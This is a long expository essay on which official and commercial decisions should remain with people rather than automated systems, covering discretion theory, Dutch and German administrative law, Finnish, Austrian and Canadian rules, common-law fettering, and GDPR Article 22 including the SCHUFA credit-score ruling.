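# Decisions that should stay with people: legal limits, moral stakes, relationships and novel cases

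## What discretion is and why some decisions are left to people

Discretion is the authority to use judgement to choose among several permissible outcomes in a case. Judges, benefits officers, doctors, loan officers and care workers all have some. Governments, employers, insurers and care services now have artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can do part of this work, so they must determine which decisions a machine may make alone and which should stay with a person. Many of the terms used to discuss this question come from the study of public administration, because public offices decide millions of cases and began automating those decisions in the 1960s.

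If a car stands in a paid parking bay without a ticket, the by-law sets the fine, and every driver in that position owes the same sum. This is a bound decision, meaning an official decision whose outcome the law fixes once the facts are clear. Now suppose the driver asks the council to waive the fine because she has lost her job, and the council has the power to waive debts in cases of hardship. The council has discretion here, because it could lawfully cancel the fine, halve it, spread it over a year or refuse. Somebody has to judge how bad her situation is and whether letting her off is fair to the drivers who paid.

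According to a 1969 definition by the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, public officers have discretion when the limits on their power let them choose whether to act and how. Goldsmith and Yang (2025) cite this definition in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, and also separate formal discretion, which rules grant, from the leeway that front-line staff feel they have. The two can differ, as when a police officer with no legal power to forgive a speeding driver still waves him on. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, surveyed how law and other disciplines use the word and found that the concept has several aspects. The formal sense matters most for automation, because a legislature or manager can grant or remove formal discretion.

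### Rules, standards and the front line

Lawyers would call the parking by-law a rule and the hardship clause a standard. A rule settles the outcome in advance for a described set of facts. A standard names a consideration, such as hardship or reasonable care, and leaves the decision-maker to work out what it requires in each case. Rules are predictable and take little effort to apply, but they work badly in cases their drafters did not foresee. Standards can fit unusual cases, but two officials may decide the same case differently. Rules are also far easier to automate. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) observe in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that a law with an if/then structure translates readily into algorithms and decision trees, while a law that only lists the interests an officer must weigh does not.

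With enough past cases, a machine learning system could work out very fine-grained rules, which might strengthen the case for rules over standards. Fagan and Levmore (2019), two law professors, argued for caution because huge data sets are rare in law. A model with little data can overfit, which means it learns accidents of its sample. It can also omit a variable that matters, and adding it sometimes reverses the relationship the model had found. They therefore did not expect AI to outperform people in law, and they favored standards over rules where such limits apply. Their forecast assumes that data are scarce, so it would be weaker if systems came to need fewer examples of the particular task.

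Standards need someone to apply them. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky described the people who do this as public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or sanctions. They judge, for example, whether an applicant is employable, or whether parents are unwilling or unable to contribute to a student's grant, because no statute answers such questions for individual cases. As Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens point out in *Automated Discretion* (2020), these officials also work under scarcity. They don't have time to investigate every family properly, so they develop routines. Lipsky claimed, in a passage that Bovens and Zouridis quote, that these routines and decisions "effectively become the public policies they carry out". When a parliament votes to help the needy, for example, who counts as needy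 depends on what thousands of welfare workers do.

Discretion is not good in itself. Before computers arrived, officials at the Dutch student grants office knew many of their applicants and sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on. According to Bovens and Zouridis, officials also decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that he could pay for his own education. The same freedom allowed both the personal attention and the prejudice. It also weakens accountability, according to Goldsmith and Yang, because the more closely officials fit decisions to the case, the harder it is for an auditor to hold them to a common standard.

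### Weizenbaum and Moor

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that there are things computers ought not to do even if they can. According to the Social Science Research Council's entry on the book, he distinguished deciding, a computational activity that can ultimately be programmed, from choosing, which is the product of judgement and takes in emotions and other non-mathematical factors. His argument reflected a wider fear that computers were strengthening an "ever more mechanistic image" that people already had of themselves, a phrase *The Limits of Computation* quotes from the book.

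Weizenbaum granted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision in a court or a psychiatric clinic, but he wrote that it would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

The philosopher James Moor answered him three years later in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979). He first argued that computers do make decisions. A program that plays checkers surveys the available moves, evaluates them and selects one, and it would be odd not to call that a decision. He said that anyone who objects that people merely use computers to decide is confusing the power to make decisions with the ability to make them. Many people may have the ability to make a president's decisions, but only the president has the power, because the voters conferred it. People can also confer decision-making power on a computer.

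Moor treated how well a computer decides as an empirical question, and he explained how to investigate it. Some decisions have clear standards. A bettor who has picked winning horses for years, for example, can show competence without a theory of how to pick them. Other decisions, such as a professor's marks for essays, have fuzzy standards, so an assessor has to examine the reasons given for each one. Moor thought computers could pass this kind of test too. MYCIN, a program with more than 200 rules for choosing antibiotics, could explain its advice to a doctor, and in a preliminary evaluation experts found 75% of its treatment recommendations acceptable. Weizenbaum had called computers outsiders to human affairs. Moor replied that an outsider may lack information but still be competent, and that a visiting physician may treat patients better than anyone in the community she visits.

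He then took three maxims that look sensible and found a counterexample to each:

- Computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. The maxim would protect a person's choice of which shoe to put on first, but it would also keep a diagnostic program out of hospitals when the program would save lives.
- Computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently. Some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth a loss of competence.
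- Computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override, that is, replace with a decision of their own. Moor imagined computer-driven cars that sharply reduced deaths, with accidents soaring whenever a passenger took over. In that situation he saw a moral argument for removing the override.

Moor's one remaining prohibition was that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values are, or how to rank them, because there are no further goals against which anyone could check the result. He also warned that a computer can cause an outcome but cannot be legally or morally responsible for it, so the people who delegate must keep asking what the machine is competent to do and how that has been shown. His example was a firm announcing that a computer has decided on layoffs of 20%, when the computer has only listed the staff with the least seniority.

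Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that the one prohibition is impossible to keep, because values are intertwined with computer decision making. A program that ranks hardship requests shows how this could happen. It has to weigh illness against unemployment, and the debtor against the council's budget, so it cannot rank requests without ordering values, even though nobody gave it the task of setting them. The objection seems right, and it shifts attention from the machine to whoever set the weights.

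### From officials to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis traced the Dutch student grants office through three stages of automation. In the first, a street-level bureaucracy, officials judged each applicant. The office introduced computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and officials gradually came to rely on categories instead of their impressions of applicants. By the early 1980s an official could in practice only accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. A 1986 statute then set out the assessment in detail, and clerks entered data from forms so that the computer could decide. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. From about 1996 the office moved towards a system-level bureaucracy, in which students enter their own data and the remaining staff maintain software, answer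 questions and deal with objections.

Their other case, the Dutch speeding fine, is closer to the parking fine. Until 1990 speeding fell under criminal law. A patrol officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine, and a judge could consider all the circumstances. In 1990 the Netherlands moved these offences into administrative law, with a fixed fine for each amount over the limit, and in time cameras supplied most of the evidence. Legislators and engineers thus turned the speeding fine into a bound decision. A driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing might once have paid less, but Bovens and Zouridis report that by 2002 the law no longer allowed a reduction and the collection agency had no way to make one.

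Designers still exercised discretion when they defined vague terms and connected one agency's records to another's, and each definition applied to every case at once. When they translated the rules on student travel expenses into an algorithm, an administrative court rejected their interpretation. A designer's mistake affects applicants across the whole country, not just those handled by one prejudiced grants officer. It is also easier to find and correct in one place.

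Zouridis and colleagues report that by 2014 computers made 77% of Dutch decisions on child benefit and decided about 90% of the 11 million income tax returns that citizens filed each year. Software developers who propose small changes to running systems and data analysts who look for patterns of fraud had also gained latitude. Front-line staff kept some discretion, partly because they could still choose how to enter a case. Goldsmith and Yang cite a study by Jorna and Wagenaar (2007) of Dutch subsidies in which the software recorded what social workers had decided but not how much discretion they had used. Proponents of the thesis limit it to large offices that process routine cases, and make no claim about schools, courts or social work.

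In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) trace the shift to hand-coded systems, in which programmers write the decision rules. They warn against applying findings about such systems to models that learn from data, general-purpose models or agents that act on their own. To code the hardship clause by hand, a programmer must turn "hardship" into thresholds that a court can read. A language model can give an answer without defining the word, which makes it much less clear who decided what it means.

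### Artificial discretion

In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) offer public managers a way to decide where to use artificial discretion. They define discretion as the execution of tasks that require nontrivial decisions. They compare human and artificial discretion on effectiveness, efficiency, equity, manageability and political feasibility, for tasks that vary in how specific they are and how complex their environment is. They argue that machines can improve discretion at the level of the task by handling more cases, costing less and raising quality, but they have serious concerns about equity, manageability and political feasibility.

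The framework sorts government uses of AI by how much discretion the system needs. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, set out its three categories:

| Use of AI | What the system does | In the parking office |
|---|---|---|
| Data generation and reduction of complexity | Produces or condenses information | Reads number plates; summarises a driver's letter |
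| Decision support and prediction | Informs or recommends while a person decides | Estimates whether the driver could pay in instalments |
| Autonomy | Decides without a person | Issues the fine |

The parking office examples are illustrations. Because the AI systems of the time were narrow, the advice given with the categories is to fully automate only decisions that are clear, repeatable and fairly simple, and otherwise to have a person decide, with AI as a tool. This is one of several published schemes for dividing cases between people and machines.

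The advice is sensible but has two weak points. First, the difficulty of a decision doesn't determine how much discretion it involves. A large company's tax bill may take months to work out although the law allows only one right answer, while waiving a small fine may take a minute and be wholly discretionary. Second, the Dutch speeding fine suggests that low discretion can be a result of automation as well as a reason for it. An agency that wants to automate can ask for a simpler law, and the law's simplicity will then appear to justify the automation.

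### Four grounds and two kinds of reason

People usually give one of four reasons for keeping a decision in human hands. The law may require it, as in Germany, where an authority may not fully automate an official act that involves discretion. The decision may have moral stakes, such as whether to take a child from its parents. The relationship may matter to the task, as between a therapist and a patient. Or the case may be unlike earlier ones. A modest example comes from Dutch child benefit, where Zouridis and colleagues found that a civil servant handled cases with an international side, such as a birth abroad, because the data were often missing or the law was too complicated to program.

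Each ground can include two different kinds of reason for leaving a decision to a person. A competence reason is that the person would decide it better, while a standing reason applies however well a machine would decide it. One can test which kind an objection is by imagining a machine that does at least as well as the best official on every measure and asking whether the objection still applies. "It will misread an unusual file" no longer would, but "The person who sends me to prison should be someone who can answer for it" might. Moor's distinction between ability and power is similar, since proof of ability does not by itself confer authority.

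Competence reasons weaken as AI improves, so anyone who relies on them should expect to recheck them every year or so. Standing reasons may not weaken, but they need more defence than they usually get, because acting on them can mean accepting worse decisions. If a machine would wrongly refuse fewer hardship requests than the council's staff, keeping the staff means more people are wrongly refused. Novelty provides mostly competence reasons, while moral stakes and relationships provide both kinds. A patient may recover faster with a human therapist, which a trial could test, or may simply want another person to know what happened to her. A legal requirement binds officials whatever they think of it, though a legislature that passed it because it doubted machines has less reason to keep it once that doubt has gone.

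### A machine that outperforms the official

Bullock and colleagues extend this argument to public administration under artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that does at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on most kinds of mental work. Narrow systems already had advantages over officials in scale, cost and quality on some tasks. AGI might by definition have them in essentially every task of government. Good government would then require widespread automation, and most decisions would go to an "artificial bureaucrat" by default, unless someone gave a reason to use a human official.

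They expect gains in fairness as well as savings. The US tax authority audits many recipients of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, in part because their returns are simple enough for a rule-based program to process. The burden has fallen disproportionately on Black single mothers. A more capable system could take context into account before opening an audit, and could also handle the complicated returns of the rich. A blanket preference for less automation would rule out replacing a crude system with one that does less harm.

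The argument is conditional. Bullock and colleagues found that the US government's inventory of more than 1,000 AI uses consisted mostly of data processing and decision support, with no agents carrying out varied and complex tasks on their own. The meaning of "quality" matters more. For a parking fine, quality means getting the facts and the sum right. The hardship request has no single correct answer, only better and worse justifications, and someone has to say what makes one better before a machine can outperform a person. A standing reason does not concern cost, scale or quality.

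Bullock and colleagues also have reservations. An organisation can answer for its AI agents much as it answers for its staff, but nobody can punish an AI system as they would a human offender, which leaves both deterrence and moral responsibility uncertain. Many agencies may also run on the same underlying model, so a single fault could spread through all of them faster than local oversight can follow. Officials with wide discretion have historically had to weigh moral considerations, take personal responsibility and stay loyal to the public interest, and the authors think it unclear whether AI agents can reliably emulate these commitments. Some of this is a concern about competence, since better engineering might produce a dependable agent, but personal responsibility looks harder to engineer.

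They expect some work to stay with people, including in-person welfare assessments and sensitive diplomacy. They use the term "nostalgic" jobs, from the economists Korinek and Juelfs (2022), for roles that persist largely because the public prefers a human decision-maker. The term implies that this preference is a matter of taste, which can change. But if a defendant has a claim to judgement by someone who can answer for the verdict, that claim still holds when most people no longer mind whether a human decides.

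## Official decisions that may not be fully automated

Some legislatures have made the legality of automating a decision depend on whether it involves discretion. Germany did so in section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act (Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz), which took effect on 1 January 2017. The version in lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* in April 2026 lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic equipment if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. An administrative act is an official ruling that settles an individual case, such as a permit or the refusal of a benefit.

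German authorities had been allowed to use automatic equipment as an aid since 1976, but lawyers disagreed about whether a machine could issue an administrative act without an official. Some thought that such an act had to express a human will. Others replied that officials form the necessary will when they hand a procedure over to the machine, and Ludwigs and Velling (2023) agree in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*. Section 35a confirmed that fully automated acts can exist.

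Section 35a applies only when a machine handles the whole case. In a partly automated procedure, as Ludwigs and Velling explain, an official establishes the facts and a machine applies the law to them. In a fully automated one, the machine also collects and checks the facts. The procedure still counts as fully automated if an official corrects an address and returns the file to the system. But section 35a no longer applies if the system refers the file to an official who decides it. Some authorities handle refusals of benefits or permits this way.

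Decision support therefore falls outside section 35a. In *Germany*, a chapter on the country's law, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) find few legal barriers to such support, but warn that officials may stop using their discretion and accept whatever the system recommends, a tendency known as automation bias. An authority could comply with section 35a by having an official confirm each recommendation, even if she gave it very little thought.

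### The two conditions

An authority may fully automate a decision only if a specific legal provision allows it. For example, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, published by Gesetze Bayern, allows regional broadcasters to issue broadcasting fee notices automatically. Another provision covers vehicle registration. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer found only a few such examples in practice.

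There is a practical reason for leaving this choice to lawmakers. When they change a rule, someone must rewrite the program, which may take a long time if it is complicated. Ludwigs and Velling argue that lawmakers should decide where they are willing to accept that delay.

The other condition is that the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. An example in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (Covilla, 2024) helps to distinguish them. A health authority must inspect fruit sellers and, if it finds rotten fruit, may close the shop, impose a fine or publish the finding in the local newspaper. The choice among these measures is discretion, because it concerns what the authority does once the legal conditions are met.

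Whether the fruit is "rotten" is a question about the conditions themselves. In most German cases, a court can replace the authority's answer to such a question with its own. In others, the court must respect the authority's assessment within certain limits. The authority then has a margin of appreciation (Beurteilungsspielraum). Examination marks are a standard example, since a judge cannot easily repeat an oral examination.

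The finance committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, proposed section 35a. It explained the exclusion by saying that discretion and the individual assessment of a case both require a human act of will, and Ludwigs and Velling agree. This reason seems to hold however capable machines become, because none would supply a human will. However, the committee also proposed letting machines issue bound decisions without any human act in the individual case. If the decision to use the machine supplies enough will for bound decisions, the committee needed another reason why it does not supply enough for discretionary ones. The most plausible reason is that discretion has to respond to the particular case, which nobody has seen yet when the machine is switched on.

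Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report a different interpretation, that the legislature wanted to limit automation to simple cases that computers could handle easily and courts could review in full. This is closer to an argument about competence.

Section 24 also requires an authority that uses automatic equipment to take account of facts reported by the person concerned if they matter to the case and the automatic process would miss them. A text from the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, contains the same duty alongside its own section 35a. Under such a rule, a parking office would have to make sure that a driver's letter explaining that the ticket machine was broken reached someone who could act on it.

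### Hard cases under the German test

Vague wording causes the first difficulty. A statute might require an authority to grant a permit unless a "prevailing public interest" stands in the way. A court can review in full whether such an interest exists, so the authority has no margin of appreciation, and the decision is bound. But someone still has to weigh the public interest against the applicant's, and the rule-based programs that German authorities mostly use can't do that. Some scholars would therefore read section 35a as excluding these decisions from full automation too. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer regret that the history of the provision doesn't support this reading. If the section is read literally, the main protection is that lawmakers may decline to permit automation.

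Discretion can also shrink to one lawful outcome, which German lawyers call a reduction of discretion to zero. For example, if a driver overstayed in a parking bay because she had a heart attack, any decision except a full waiver might be unlawful. Martini and Lorse, whom Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite, think automation may be permissible in such cases because no choice is left to make. But somebody has to recognise that only one outcome remains, which usually requires looking at the whole case. Full automation seems workable only where a few recorded facts always lead to the same result.

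Internal guidelines are a borderline case. A council might instruct its staff to halve the fine for anyone who receives unemployment benefit, and it would then normally have to treat similar drivers alike. That instruction is definite enough to code. But the council still has legal discretion, and a driver in unusual circumstances may have a good argument for a full waiver. A program that applied the guideline but referred any letter containing additional facts to an official would be easier to defend than one that applied it to everybody.

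Legal scholars are more confident in ruling out full automation for planning decisions, other acts that balance competing interests, and procedures in which third parties or other authorities must take part.

### What happens after a breach

Under German law, an unlawful act usually binds the person who receives it until an authority or court sets it aside, so she has to challenge it before the deadline. But a void act has no legal effect from the start.

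If an authority automates a bound decision without legal permission, scholars generally consider the act unlawful but not void. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe the breach as a procedural error that may be irrelevant under section 46 of the Act, which can prevent a person from having an act annulled if the error clearly didn't affect the outcome. An authority could often argue this about a bound decision, because an official would have had to reach the same result. But the authority can't repair the automated act afterwards, and would have to open new proceedings to issue a human one.

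The consequences are most serious if the authority automates a decision that required discretion or a margin of appreciation, the kind that section 35a was mainly meant to exclude. Nobody has made the judgement the law required, so the decision is defective in content as well as procedure, and may be void.

Even so, section 35a is an ordinary statute and gives way to more specific ones, so lawmakers could permit the automation of a discretionary decision in a particular field. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that the section is mainly meant to limit and caution the legislature. It makes lawmakers consider whether to allow automation.

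### Tax, social benefits and Bavaria

Germany's separate procedural codes for tax and social benefits have looser rules on automation. Section 155(4) of the Tax Code lets the tax office assess tax fully automatically unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code has a similar rule for administrative acts about benefits. Neither section requires a further provision for each type of decision. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, notes that the authority itself has discretion over whether to automate fully.

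Under these codes, whether a decision may be fully automated depends on the individual file, whereas under section 35a it depends on the type of legal power. This makes the codes more adaptable, because an authority can automate more cases as its systems improve. It also requires more trust in the authority, which has to notice when a file needs attention.

In tax assessment, three events can send a return to an official:

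- The tax office's risk management system flags it as unusual. The criteria are confidential, so taxpayers cannot tailor their returns to them.
- Staff select it in a random check.
- The taxpayer asks for individual treatment, in a field on the return provided for this purpose.

The random check matters because a risk system can only flag the kinds of problem it is built to detect. Staff who also read some of the returns it passed may discover what it misses. The taxpayer's request covers circumstances that she knows about and the tax office doesn't. The other two codes don't specify how a person should ask for this kind of attention, which Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer attribute to the much wider range of procedures those codes cover.

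Most of Germany's sixteen states follow the federal test in their own administration. Ludwigs and Velling counted seven that had copied section 35a and six whose law incorporates the federal Act by reference. Bremen and Thuringia had no explicit rule in 2023, although Bremen's 1947 constitution contains the sentence "Man outranks technology and machines". Ludwigs and Velling thought full automation was probably unlawful in both states, except for long-established forms.

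Article 5(2) of Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022, by contrast, does not ban automating discretion. It requires authorities to check their automated equipment regularly for suitability, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and to provide suitable controls and legal protection whenever they use AI. They must also offer advice and hearings in non-digital form, with contact details that are easy to find. Ludwigs and Velling add that authorities may enforce a fully automated act immediately only if a statute authorises this. This approach relies on supervising the system and giving people access to an official, but regular checks may show that the equipment works well on average without showing whether it was right about one unusual applicant.

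The federal rule could also change. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, has welcomed a federal modernisation agenda that includes a legal basis for fully automated administrative acts.

### Finland, Austria and Canada

Finland adopted general rules on automated decisions in 2023, after the Parliamentary Ombudsman and parliament's Constitutional Law Committee found serious problems with how agencies were already automating them. *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025) explains that an agency may automate a decision if the case needs no individual consideration, or if a civil servant or other case handler has already considered it individually. For example, an official could judge whether a family has special needs, and a program could then calculate the payment and issue the decision.

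Finnish law also allows only rule-based systems to make the decision, which means that people must have defined all its conditions beforehand. Agencies may use machine learning to assist officials but not to decide. The wording of Section 35a has no such restriction, though German authorities mainly use rule-based programs.

Liability was a major reason for the Finnish rules, because the constitution makes each civil servant personally liable for official acts. The immigration service had proposed making its manager liable for automated decisions, but the Constitutional Law Committee rejected this as formal and artificial. Agencies must now document who prepares, approves and checks an automated process, test the process and monitor its results. Employees who aren't civil servants carry the same criminal liability when they do this work. If someone asks an agency to review a decision, a person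 must normally conduct the review.

The Finnish test has a weak point, because an agency that wants to automate helps decide whether it may. The agency has some latitude to determine which types of case need no individual consideration, and Mäntylä and colleagues report that it can be hard to tell whether a legal phrase allows discretion. Section 35a gives lawmakers more of the decision about whether to automate.

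Austria's current rule is stricter and applies whether or not a decision involves discretion. Under the general procedure act, a person must approve an authority's decisions, according to notes published by Parlament Österreich on a 2026 draft law. The draft would create a legal basis for fully automated decisions.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, requires federal departments to assess a system's likely effects on matters such as people's rights, health and economic interests, and to assign it one of four impact levels based on the result. Systems at the lower two levels may decide without direct human involvement, but at the upper two a person must make the final decision.

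The Canadian levels and the German test can give opposite answers. Refusing someone a disability pension may be a bound decision with severe effects, while waiving a small fine may be a discretionary decision with slight ones. Section 35a would let lawmakers permit automation of the pension decision but not the waiver. The Canadian levels would tend to keep a person in charge of the pension decision and let a machine decide the waiver. The Canadian approach is better targeted at preventing harm from wrong decisions. But the Directive is an internal government policy, so it cannot settle whether a machine can lawfully use a power that parliament gave to an official.

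### Fettering and delegation in the common law

Courts in common-law countries have long limited how officials use discretion, and these limits apply to software too. An official must not fetter her discretion by treating a policy as binding and so never properly considering the case in front of her. She also must not delegate her power to somebody else unless the law, usually a statute, allows it.

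Suppose a council officer with the power to waive parking fines for hardship buys a program that scores each request, and she refuses every request that scores below 50. A driver could argue that she fettered her discretion by letting the threshold decide. The driver could instead argue that the program made the decision and that no statute allowed the officer to delegate it. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, a study of Canadian law, regards unauthorised delegation to an algorithm as similar to fettering.

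Neither rule forbids guidelines. Canadian courts accept that an agency may use them to make similar cases come out alike, provided that its officials remain free to depart from them. An internal guideline that fixes how officials use their discretion might make automation permissible in Germany, but in Canada it could make the decision unlawful if officials treated it as binding. Canadian law still treats a decision as discretionary when only one reasonable outcome is left, and the official is still expected to reach it in the proper way.

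McCann draws guidance on software from older cases about tribunals whose members met to discuss pending decisions. The courts allowed such meetings as long as attendance was voluntary, discussion kept to law and policy, and the members who had heard a case decided it. In *Tremblay*, the Supreme Court of Canada objected to a referral process that sought a consensus among people who weren't responsible for the decision. McCann infers that an agency should not force officials to use an algorithmic tool unless the legislature has directed it to, and should not set case targets that officials could meet only by relying on the tool. The cases were about meetings, so McCann is extrapolating, but the pressure on an official seems similar.

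McCann does not object to using an algorithm as an aid. In his example, an animal shelter's program reads adoption forms and recommends approving, rejecting or further reviewing each applicant. An employee looks at what the program has highlighted, checks the rest of the form for any reason to depart from the recommendation, finds none and follows it. McCann thinks the employee has exercised discretion. This seems right if she actually reads the form and has time to disagree.

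### Can an algorithm exercise discretion?

McCann argues more broadly that an algorithm may take over a decision only where the legislature has left little discretion. On this view, an algorithm may issue Vancouver's dog licences, because anyone who supplies the required information and pays the fee receives one. A person must still decide whether a dog has "a known propensity" to attack without provocation, because that requires judging the animal's history.

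His argument depends on the meaning of discretion in public law, which he says is a process of reasoned decision-making that considers the relevant factors and commits the decision-maker to applying the law to the particular person's circumstances. Different outcomes alone are not evidence of discretion. If an algorithm follows fixed instructions, its designers have fettered the discretion in advance, and if it varies its answers at random, it is arbitrary, which the law also forbids. On this view, even an algorithm whose decisions matched those of good officials would be open to objection, because nobody would have exercised the discretion that the legislature expected.

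This is a standing reason, but fixed instructions and randomness may not be the only options. A language model that reads a hardship letter can respond to a fact its designers never listed, and its answer need not be random. McCann could reply that training has still set the limits of its decisions in advance. But training and experience also shape how an official reacts to a new file, and nobody says this fetters her discretion. The point about commitment is harder to answer, because a program can't stand behind a refusal as an official can.

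The legal part of the argument is the strongest. It applies Moor's distinction between ability and power. However well a machine performs, an agency needs legal authority to transfer an official's power to it. The common-law rules do not prevent a legislature from granting that authority.

### Encoding discretion in legal software

Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023) tried to represent discretion in software without having the software exercise it. They applied their system, s(LAW), to admissions to publicly funded secondary schools in the Madrid region. Most of the criteria are fixed, such as having a sibling at the school or living nearby, but each school may also award some points for other circumstances it chooses. With a conventional program, a programmer would have to decide in advance how the school would award those points.

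s(LAW) produces alternative outcomes instead. It uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which one set of rules can have several consistent solutions. For a discretionary criterion, the programmer writes a pair of rules. One makes the criterion apply unless the program can conclude that it does not, and the other makes it not apply unless the program can conclude that it does. Either conclusion is consistent with the rules, so the program generates one solution in which the school uses the criterion and another in which it doesn't. It explains each in ordinary language, and the school chooses.

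The same method handles vague terms. Pupils normally need a connection with the school's district to count as living nearby. The law makes an exception for "force majeure", meaning extraordinary events outside anyone's control, but does not list those events. In a demonstration with six sample pupils, the third met the general requirements but lived outside the district. The program found that she could have a place only if force majeure applied. It also marked where a missing document would change the result, as it did for the fourth pupil.

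The program can also rule out unlawful choices. It accepted a criterion favouring foreign pupils, which let the fifth pupil in, and rejected one favouring a particular ethnic group, so the sixth was refused. But the programmers had already entered as facts that both criteria promoted diversity and that the ethnic one discriminated by race. In a real dispute, the parties might disagree about both points. s(LAW) is therefore useful for showing an official which choices are open and the assumptions behind each, but a person still has to make the legal judgements, some of them before the program runs.

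According to Covilla, Estonia considered going further, with a draft amendment to its procedure act that would have let expert systems make discretionary decisions. These systems apply rules written by people, and they would have chosen among alternatives set out in internal guidelines. Critics objected that the draft excluded machine learning and did not allow for cases in which human judgement is essential. A common-law court might also object that an agency fetters its discretion by writing down every alternative in advance, unless the statute allows this.

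Covilla would permit AI in some discretionary decisions, particularly those that depend on correlations and predictions. He finds no explicit ban in Spanish, EU or US law and treats Germany as the exception, but his comparison leaves out Finland, whose rules are also restrictive. The lack of a ban doesn't settle the question in Spain. Arias and colleagues report that most Spanish legal scholars reject full automation of discretionary decisions, and Spain's non-binding Digital Rights Charter calls for statutory authorisation and safeguards.

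Covilla's proposal conflicts with McCann's less often than it first appears, because many of Covilla's examples concern how an agency uses its own resources. He suggests that a model could choose which fruit sellers to inspect or how to assign transport staff. These choices are discretionary and affect people, but they don't usually determine anyone's rights. If a model sends an inspector to the wrong shop, the owner loses an hour, and the inspector can see that the fruit is fresh. If the model also ordered the shop to close, the owner would have a much stronger claim to a decision by someone who had considered the case.

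## Legal rights to a human decision on credit, jobs, insurance and court cases

Whether section 35a permits automation depends on the kind of power an authority uses. Other laws apply because of how a decision affects a person, whether or not the decision-maker has discretion. They cover banks, employers and insurers as well as public offices, so they can apply to a refused loan or a refused pension. Some require a person to make the decision, while others only require someone to check it or to be available if somebody complains.

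### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known law of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the EU treats the article as a prohibition, so a company that breaks it acts unlawfully even if the customer never objects.

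Because the prohibition applies only to "solely" automated decisions, a bank might try to avoid it by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal that the computer proposes. European data protection authorities don't accept this. Under their joint guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case that netzpolitik.org describes in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. Uber had deactivated the accounts of four drivers after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. The company said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

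A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by ending a contract or refusing a benefit. The words "similarly significant" extend the article to people who had no right to what they wanted. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. A film recommendation clearly falls outside the article, but it is less clear whether personalised prices do.

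There are three exceptions. A company may decide automatically if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if she has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises it. Germany's automated tax assessments depend on a statute of this kind. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must itself provide suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

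A bank that qualifies for an exception may therefore have a computer refuse an applicant within seconds, so in practice she has a right only to have an employee review the refusal if she asks. How often this happens depends mostly on the contract exception. Regulators have interpreted the word "necessary" in that exception narrowly, so a lender cannot rely on it just because a computer is cheaper than its staff.

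### The SCHUFA ruling

Lenders often buy credit scores from another company, which makes it unclear who made the decision. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the results to banks and shops. After a lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the weight given to each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it had not made a decision, because its customers chose whether to lend.

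In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when establishing, carrying out or ending a contract. SCHUFA had automated the calculation but claimed that it made no decision. If the court had agreed, Article 22 might have applied to nobody, because the lender could point to an employee who took part in its decision. The lender also could not explain the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to the refusal of a consumer loan almost every time.

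The reasoning seems to extend to other scores that companies buy, such as rankings of job applicants or fraud warnings about tenants. It also means that a system can fall under Article 22 even if its owner describes it as decision support. Section 35a, by contrast, does not cover decision support.

The meaning of "drawing strongly on" a score is less clear. If a lender follows the score in 98% of cases, that is evidence of heavy reliance but not proof, because an accurate score and a careful loan officer would usually agree anyway. It would help to know whether the officer looked at anything besides the score, and what happened when she disagreed with it.

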